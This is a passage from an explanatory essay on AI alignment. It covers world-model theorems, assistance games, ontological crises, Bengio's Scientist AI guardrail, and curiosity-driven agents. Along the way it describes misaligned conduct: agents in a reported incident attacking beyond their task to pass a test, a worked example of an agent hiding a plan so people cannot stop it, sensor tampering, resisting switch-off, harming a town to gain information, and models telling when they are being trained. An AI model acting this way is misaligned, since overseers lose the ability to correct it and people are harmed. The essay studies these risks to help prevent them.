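|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.07 |

An agent can therefore fail most of the time and still need an accurate model, provided that it sometimes succeeds at very long tasks. The guarantee of accuracy is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the model of an agent with *n* = 101 and a failure rate of 10% could be wrong by up to 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Many of the disasters that people most want an agent to foresee are rare, so general competence does little to guarantee that it will foresee them.

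The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect at its goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as more training allowed the agents to achieve longer goals.

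An earlier theorem concerns agents that adapt to new surroundings instead of new goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model, one that predicts the effects of interventions. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. When the agent is close to optimal, the model's error is at most roughly proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its surroundings, such as classifying images, though Richens and Everitt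 expect the result to extend to other tasks.

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to both cases, under two conditions. The agent must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because it could achieve half by tossing a coin between the two buttons, which would reveal nothing. The goals must also refer to the true state of the world, because an agent whose goals refer only to its observations may succeed perfectly without knowing that state.

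In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxed the requirement that an agent do well on every test goal, requiring only that it do well on average. The limit on the average error then never falls below the agent's average shortfall in performance, however long the tasks are. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

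To keep computing digits over the long term, the pi agent needs accurate beliefs about chips, electricity and anyone who might switch it off, but it may never need accurate beliefs about fish in a nearby river. In the two-plan example, the output-only agent has good reason to correct its mistake about output, and that correction harms people. It has no reason to find out what plan Y does to human welfare unless people's reaction would affect its output.

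The same world model can also serve opposite goals. Both the 2024 and 2025 papers point out that an accurate model lets an agent find good plans for any well-defined objective. If someone removed welfare from the balanced agent's goal, the agent could choose plan Y without learning anything new about the factory.

Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract the world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. This could help even if the agent had a bad goal. But the method works only if the agent tries its best at every test goal, and it requires a great many test goals. According to Nayebi, the number is proportional to *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the small simulated world with *n* = 50, that is about 100,000 goals. A world described by just 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states,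 and with five actions the same calculation gives more than 10²⁰ goals. Overseers would need a far more efficient method, which Richens and colleagues leave to future work.

### What language models know about morality

Unlike the pi agent, a language model learns a lot about human values whether or not it needs them for a task, because people write about them so often. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this moral understanding makes language models much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad supports their argument by citing GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumors. He also asked GPT-4o about the game in which a simpler agent had learned to collect keys and ignore chests. It replied that hoarding keys would be a poor strategy, since the game gives points for opening chests.

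Understanding of this kind helps prevent one sort of failure. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. A language model told to look after tomatoes would know that nobody wants it to do this. If training has given it the goal of doing what people mean, it can use that knowledge to fill in what they forgot to say.

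An agent can know what people mean and still pursue something else. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom points out that even someone who rejects this view should expect some knowledgeable agents not to care what people mean. Even if a moral belief can motivate an agent by itself, a strong enough opposing desire could outweigh it. A very intelligent system might also never form such beliefs, or might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires.

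Unlike GPT-4o in Thorstad's test, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had something to gain, and METR found that knowing the attack was outside their task rarely stopped them. OpenAI's agents were far better at staying within bounds when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. If the instructions made the difference, the models were able to follow a limit they had ignored in the original setting. Neither finding supports the view that a model will follow a rule just because it knows the rule.

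A model's answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence about its goals. Suppose that training gives a system good goals nine times in ten. A system with good goals answers a moral question correctly 99% of the time, and one with bad goals does so 95% of the time, because it knows the answer too. A right answer raises the probability of good goals only from 90% to 90.4%. Now suppose that researchers offer the system a harmful shortcut to a better score. Systems with good goals refuse it 95% of the time, but those with bad goals refuse only 30% of the time, because refusing means giving up a gain. A refusal raises the probability of good goals from 90% to 96.6%. These figures are invented, but a refusal would still be stronger evidence than a right answer as long as bad goals reduce refusals by a larger proportion than they reduce right answers.

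Knowing what people want can also help an agent keep them from stopping it. Suppose the output-only agent thinks there is a 50% chance that people will object to plan Y and stop it before it produces anything. It then expects 4 units from Y and chooses X. With a better understanding of what people notice and how they react, it might hide the plan well enough to reduce that chance to 10%. It would then expect 7.2 units from Y and choose it.

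### Making people's wishes the goal

Knowledge of human values would be more useful for safety if the agent's goal were to satisfy those values, whatever they turned out to be. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, formalized this idea in 2016. In their model, now called an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn it from what the person says and does.

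Suppose a machine knows what factory plans X and Y would do, but doesn't know whether people care about the quantity that its designers labeled "welfare". If they don't, X is worth 5 to them and Y is worth 8. If they do, X is worth 10 and Y is worth −2. Let *r* be the probability the machine assigns to people caring. Its expected utility is 5 + 5*r* from X and 8 − 10*r* from Y.

If *r* is 10%, the machine expects 5.5 from X and 7 from Y, so it would choose Y if it had to decide alone. If it can ask first and people answer correctly, it chooses the plan they prefer and expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. It should therefore be willing to give up to 1.2 units, the difference between 8.2 and 7, to hear the answer. An agent that cared only about output would give up nothing, because learning people's preferences would not change what it wanted.

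The machine has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain. If asking takes 0.2 units, it should ask only when *r* is above about 1.7%. A machine that has wrongly settled on 1% will carry out plan Y without asking and see little point in letting people stop it. If it began by ruling out the possibility that people care, so that *r* was exactly zero, no later evidence could raise *r*.

A wrong model of how people behave can be just as misleading. Suppose *r* is 50% and people tell the machine to go ahead with plan Y. If it thinks people answer correctly 95% of the time, it lowers *r* to 5%, values Y at 7.5 and X at 5.25, and goes ahead with Y. But people might have said yes whatever they valued, as drivers did in 1922 because they didn't know about the harm. Their answer would then be no evidence, and *r* should stay at 50%, which makes X worth 7.5 and Y only 3.

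In an assistance game, a more accurate model of people and their mistakes usually makes the machine safer. But developers must first give the machine the goal of doing what people want, and the evidence about language models suggests that this is harder than teaching it what people want. They must also decide whose wishes count when people disagree, and whether to count wishes that the machine has changed.

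### Could an agent reason its way to good goals?

Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would reason its way to ethical goals, even if nobody had managed to give it any. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) starts from the observation that most goals are too complicated to program. Even "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometers long, or clips that nobody could use because the agent has turned all the paper and people into more clips. Since programmers can't answer all these questions in advance, the agent will have to learn what its final goal is.

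To learn that one goal is better than another, an agent needs a standard to judge them by, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the agent's possible goals, plans and beliefs fit together. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value company more than money, and most readers think he has improved his goals, not just swapped them.

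Petersen next argues that to be coherent over time, an agent must plan in cooperation with its future selves. Petersen's example is Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital.

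For software, a future self is hard to tell apart from a copy or a redesigned descendant. Petersen therefore expects a superintelligence to see itself as one of a series of agents that pass on their goals. He adds that the series includes the people who designed it. An agent working out what "paperclip" means would ask why its designers wanted paperclips, and conclude that they wanted useful ones. It would also find no sharp distinction between the designers' goals and other people's, so it would look for goals that fit with everyone's. Petersen thinks this amounts to ethical reasoning.

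The backward step is the weakest. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then work for what it wants now, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A woman who learns that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm can still coherently become a dentist. Similarly, the paperclip agent could fully understand why people wanted paperclips and still prefer 20-nanometer ones.

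Coherent goals can also be cruel. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims, with complete consistency, to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen also accepts that his argument doesn't apply to an agent with a simple goal that it doesn't need to learn. For example, programmers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so exactly that the agent has nothing to interpret.

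Petersen's premise that complicated goals have to be learned fits today's language models well, since nobody writes their goals in code. But most of that learning happens in training, where goals are shaped by the behavior developers reward rather than by the model's reasoning about which goals cohere best. If training leaves some goals unsettled, a capable model might settle them by reasoning as Petersen describes, but it might also adopt whatever goals are easiest to achieve.

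Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thought each of his claims was plausible but recognized that they were much less plausible together. He also agreed with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

### When new knowledge unsettles a goal

Petersen notes that an agent's beliefs can limit what it can sensibly aim for. An agent that learns that a material doesn't exist can no longer plan to make paperclips out of it. New knowledge can also disturb the goal itself, if the goal depends on concepts that the agent has stopped using. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its world model contains.

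Suppose an agent has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. The new model predicts the world better, but the agent's utility function still refers to things that the model doesn't contain. The agent can't compare plans until it translates its goal into the new model's terms.

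De Blanc tested a way of translating goals on a smaller example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc looked for a translation that would let each model stand in for the other:

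1. Take a square in the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of a move.
3. Translate the result back and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and check that both models also predict the same observations.

His program started with random translations and adjusted them to reduce the differences. The best result of ten runs matched the right-hand ends of the two corridors, so the agent would still go where most people would expect. The middle square of the new five-square corridor corresponded about equally to the second and third squares of the original four. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, its translated utility function would give 1 to the second square of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the third.

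A translation that preserves an agent's predictions may not preserve what its developers cared about. Suppose they tell an agent to protect the people in a town, but its later world model has no separate category for people, only for systems that process information in certain ways. If a detailed simulation of the town would behave exactly like the real one, de Blanc's method provides no basis for distinguishing them. The agent might then let the real town fall into ruin as long as the simulation kept running. The developers may never have thought to rule this out.

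Many changes of theory would cause much less trouble. People kept heating their homes to the same temperatures after physicists adopted quantum mechanics, because the new theory makes nearly the same predictions as the old one about everyday events at home. The pi agent is also fairly safe from such crises, since no discovery in physics can change the digits of pi. It might still have to decide what counts as computing a digit, for instance if a quantum computer held many possible digits at once.

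Programmers could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, since the sensors stay the same when the agent's theories change. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, not the readings. An agent with such a goal might tamper with its thermometer instead of heating the room, and a better understanding of thermometers would make that easier.

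He suggested instead that programmers define the goal in one model they understand and have a program translate it into a family of other models before they switch the agent on. His method works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. A faster method would still cover only the models the programmers had thought to include, and someone choosing models in 1890 would not have included quantum mechanics.

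## Proposals for an AI that only seeks the truth

If it is this hard to give an AI system the right goal, and to keep that goal intact as its theories change, developers could try to build a system with no goal. It would only answer questions about what is true and leave the decisions to people. A different proposal is to make truth the system's final goal. The two are easy to confuse because both are meant to produce an AI that only seeks knowledge. But a system with truth as its final goal might change the world in order to learn about it, for example by damming a river to see what happens.

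### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose the best-known plan for removing an AI's goals, a system called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would not prefer any outcome to another and could only give probabilities as answers.

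It has two main parts. The first is a world model that generates theories about what causes what. It weights each theory by its prior (how probable the theory was before the data came in) multiplied by how probable the theory makes the data. Shorter theories have higher priors, with each extra bit needed to write a theory down halving its prior. The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

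Suppose there are two theories of how a new drug works. Theory A is two bits shorter than theory B, so its prior is four times as high. Theory B makes the trial results twice as probable, so A ends up with twice the weight of B, or two-thirds against one-third. If A predicts a 1% chance of liver damage and B predicts 40%, the inference machine reports

2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 40% ≈ 14%.

A system that used only the leading theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a system that relies entirely on one good explanation scores as well as one that considers them all.

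There are too many theories to average over exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average. It could train on examples generated by the world model, and more computing power should make the approximation more accurate. But researchers had tried these methods only on short theories within particular fields, using networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems.

Scientist AI would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true. If it read a fuel company's claim that leaded petrol is safe, it would consider that the company might have said so because the petrol is safe or because the company had a financial interest in saying so. A language model trained to continue text might just learn to repeat the claim.

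The same probabilities could be used to check other AI systems, a use that Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action would cause harm, and the surrounding software blocks it if that chance is above a limit. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would stop an agent from giving patients the new drug, even though the drug is safe according to the leading theory. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Whoever builds Scientist AI would therefore have to keep up with the companies that build agents.

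### Keeping goals out

A system that only makes predictions could still acquire a goal if its developers rewarded it in the wrong way. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. A system that forecasts electricity demand, for instance, would be right more often if every household used the same amount every day. They therefore want training to reward only how well the system explains a fixed set of data and never what happens after people read its answers.

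Some predictions also make themselves true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm. If the AI publishes a forecast of 5%, they stay calm and the forecast is accurate. If it publishes 95%, they withdraw their money, the bank's chance of failing rises to 95%, and that forecast is accurate too. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast to give, so an AI with a hidden preference could choose the one that leads to the outcome it prefers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Only the 5% forecast is accurate in that case, because the customers have no forecast to react to.

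Another worry is that one of the system's theories might contain an agent with a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would divide a theory's prior probability by 1,024. The theory could make up for this by making the data 1,024 times as likely, so their reply assumes that the hidden goal doesn't improve the theory's predictions. They expect the goal to make the predictions worse, because planning would use computing power needed for prediction, but they say the threat needs more research.

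People could also supply the goal. Someone might ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next to make money, do what it answers, report the result and ask again. Together, the person and the system would form an agent, even though the system only answered questions. Scientist AI could also tell someone how to make a weapon, since an honest answer can be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues rely on the guardrail, security measures and law to prevent such misuse.

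### What has happened since 2025

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The project's most detailed result so far concerns the part that makes predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove mathematically that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to make this predictor dangerous. To cause serious harm and get past its own guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that training would not tend to favor them because it never rewards a prediction for its consequences.

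The argument depends on how the errors are related. Suppose a disaster requires 20 wrong answers, each with a 10% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. If a single flaw causes all of them, the chance could be as high as 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it matters whether one flaw in training could produce many errors in the same direction.

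The proof also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or agents that someone builds around the predictor. It measures safety by what one could infer from the available data, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data give no sign of. It also relies on separating claims from facts in the training data. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this step but don't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

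The 2026 design also makes the guardrail more sensitive to rare disasters by comparing the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't. An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 0.001% to 0.005% then counts about the same as one that raises it from 1% to 5%, because both multiply the odds by about five. A fixed 5% limit on the chance of harm would let the first answer through.

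There is less to report about working systems. LawZero lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods disturb a model in a similar way, so a model might be able to tell that it is in training. That would be a reason to distrust good behavior during training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

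In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

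Those first products may be less safe than the theory predicts. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing model into a guardrail first and train a system from scratch later. An existing model has already learned to imitate and please people, which Bengio and colleagues consider the main sources of unwanted goals. LawZero is also working on agentic extensions of Scientist AI, which the 2026 proof doesn't cover.

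### Can a system do science without pursuing anything?

Even if Scientist AI works as planned, it may not be able to do the most valuable research. Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue that any AI able to do new science on a large scale will behave as if it were pursuing outcomes. They have in mind projects like curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb. Their argument has four steps:

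1. People can specify such a project only by its outcome. They can give a baker a recipe, but nobody knows the steps that lead to a cure for cancer. They can only ask for a treatment that removes the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.
2. The project will meet many obstacles that nobody foresaw, so developers can't prepare the system with a response to each.
3. The only thing the right responses have in common is that they still lead to the outcome. A system that reliably finds them must therefore be able to work out which actions lead there, and take them.
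4. The system will have to learn new facts and skills on the way. This changes what it can do and may change how it behaves, so tests from before the project may no longer apply.

Gillen and Barnett add that training based on behavior doesn't determine which outcome a system will pursue, because many different goals would produce the same behavior in training. They conclude that a system able to cure cancer would probably pursue something its developers did not intend.

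The third step is plausible, but pursuing an outcome is not always dangerous. A chess program can find moves that lead to a win even in new positions, but it has no way to act outside the game. Cancer research, by contrast, needs laboratories, money and patients, so a system that had to overcome every obstacle to a cure would have to deal with people who refused to supply them.

Defenders of Scientist AI can reply that no single system has to do the whole job. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, the AI turns data into theories and suggests experiments to help decide between them. People then run the experiments and add the results to the data. If an infection kills the laboratory's mice, people decide whether to replace them or try something else, so people are the ones working toward an outcome. This also weakens the fourth step. New data would change the system's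 probabilities, but without a goal, it would have no reason to act on them.

This division of labor limits how much faster research can go. If each research cycle takes 30 days, with 20 for theory and ten for laboratory work, an AI that did the theory instantly would make the research three times as fast. Gillen and Barnett think that AI would have to make AI alignment research 30 times as fast to be really useful. With the same division of labor, the work left to people could then take no more than one day in 30.

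The amount of work people must do varies by field. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that a system can check its candidate solutions at almost no cost in mathematics and the search for computer programs, while in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI without goals might therefore speed up mathematics a great deal and medicine much less. Zitnik still wants scientists to choose which medical experiments to pursue, with AI reviewing the hypotheses as results arrive.

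The table shows which tasks each argument covers.

| Task | Could a system without goals do it? | Does Gillen and Barnett's argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a molecule's properties from existing data | Yes | Hardly, since the system meets no obstacles in the outside world |
| Proving a given theorem | Perhaps, with separate software to direct the search | To the search, which can stay inside a computer |
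| Suggesting one experiment | Yes, if people choose the question and run it | Weakly |
| Suggesting hundreds of experiments that people run without question | Only in name | Strongly |
| Running a project to cure cancer | No | Fully |

The division of labor is most likely to fail in the fourth task. If people carry out the system's suggestions without being able to judge them, they add no independent judgment, and the system plays much the same role as when someone asks it what to do next to make money. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the AI for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals. They also warn that an AI designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and suggest preventing it from considering experiments that involve such tampering. Without such limits, a system that chose experiments for the information they yield would be close to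 the second proposal.

### An agent that wants knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to explore its world entirely. Unlike the pi agent, which has reason to learn something only if it might change a decision, this agent values knowledge for its own sake. Its utility depends on how much it learns, so it needs no teacher or outside reward.

The version by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, is designed for worlds in which some events happen by chance. The agent considers many theories of its world and gives each a probability *w*. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities,

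H = −Σ *w* log₂ *w*,

which is zero when it is sure of one theory and one bit when it is split evenly between two. The information it gains from an observation is its entropy before the observation minus its entropy afterwards. As *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains, the gain it can expect from an action is

Σ *w*(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ).

Here ν is a theory, ξ is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions, and KL measures how far the theory's predictions are from that average. The agent therefore prefers actions for which its theories predict different results.

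An earlier kind of agent instead valued observations that were hard to predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such an agent. Suppose an agent considers two theories equally likely and can make one of three observations, each with two possible results that look equally likely to it.

| Observation | Unpredictability | Information about the theories |
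|---|---|---|
| A test that always identifies the right theory | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| A toss of a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The earlier agent would value all three equally. Orseau said in an interview that it might even watch an untuned television forever (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). The later agent would choose the first test and ignore the coin, because both theories make the same prediction about it.

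Orseau sees an important advantage in this goal, which is that an agent that wants knowledge gains nothing by producing its own evidence, since it already knows what it put there. An agent that wants a reward may instead learn to seize control of whatever delivers the reward. Wanting knowledge would therefore protect an agent against one kind of cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, could have passed their test with flags they had worked out, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have learned nothing from submitting a flag it already knew to be right.

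However, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that knowledge-seeking agents differ from a standard reward-seeking agent only in their utility functions. They would still have the usual reasons to want energy, faster computers and better instruments. Orseau and colleagues showed that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps it can't escape from. An agent learns nothing after people switch it off, so the same reasoning would probably lead it to resist being switched off.

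### Would a curious AI keep people around?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI would be safer if it were as curious as possible and tried to understand the universe. He said such an AI would want to preserve humanity because the universe is more interesting with people in it.

This argument has some merit. A curious agent that wiped out humanity would lose the chance to answer most questions about people, including questions it had not thought of yet. People also keep producing new languages, inventions and music. An agent with plenty of other things to study might well leave people alone so that it could keep learning from them.

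But a curious agent may learn more by disturbing people than by watching them. Suppose it has two equally likely theories of how a town behaves in a crisis. Both predict the same behavior on an ordinary day, so the agent can't learn which is right by watching the town on such a day. Under one theory, cutting off the water has an 80% chance of causing panic, and under the other the chance is 20%. Cutting it off would therefore give the agent an expected 0.28 bits of information, the same as the 80% test in the table. An agent that values only information would cut off the water unless it could learn more by doing something else. Russell's imagined cancer researcher gave people tumors to find a cure, but this agent would harm people just to gain information.

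People might also become less interesting as the agent learned about them. Imagine that it starts with 100 bits of uncertainty about people and resolves half of what remains each year. It gains 50 bits in the first year, 25 in the second, 12.5 in the third and 6.25 in the fourth. If it could turn people's cities and farmland into instruments that provided 5 bits a year about something else, then from the fifth year on it would learn more from the instruments than from people. Only 6.25 bits of uncertainty about people would remain after the fourth year, less than the instruments would provide in two years.

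Musk could answer that people change and do new things. If this gave the agent more than 5 bits a year to learn, it would keep learning more from people than from the instruments. Whether it did would depend on what the agent counts as information. The agent of Orseau and colleagues places no value on hard-to-predict events if its theories agree about their probabilities. Once it had settled on a good theory of how people compose music, a new song might teach it no more than another coin toss.

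Even an agent that never lost interest in people might not need eight billion of them. A few thousand in a laboratory could be enough for most of its questions, and it would have no reason to care whether they were happy unless that affected what it could learn. If it already knew a lot about happy people, it might learn more from unhappy ones.

Developers could avoid some of these results by giving the agent values besides curiosity, such as a concern for people's welfare or a rule against experimenting on them without their consent. An agent that cared enough about the townspeople would leave their water on. But this concern would then be protecting them, rather than the agent's curiosity, and developers would still have to find a way to instill it.
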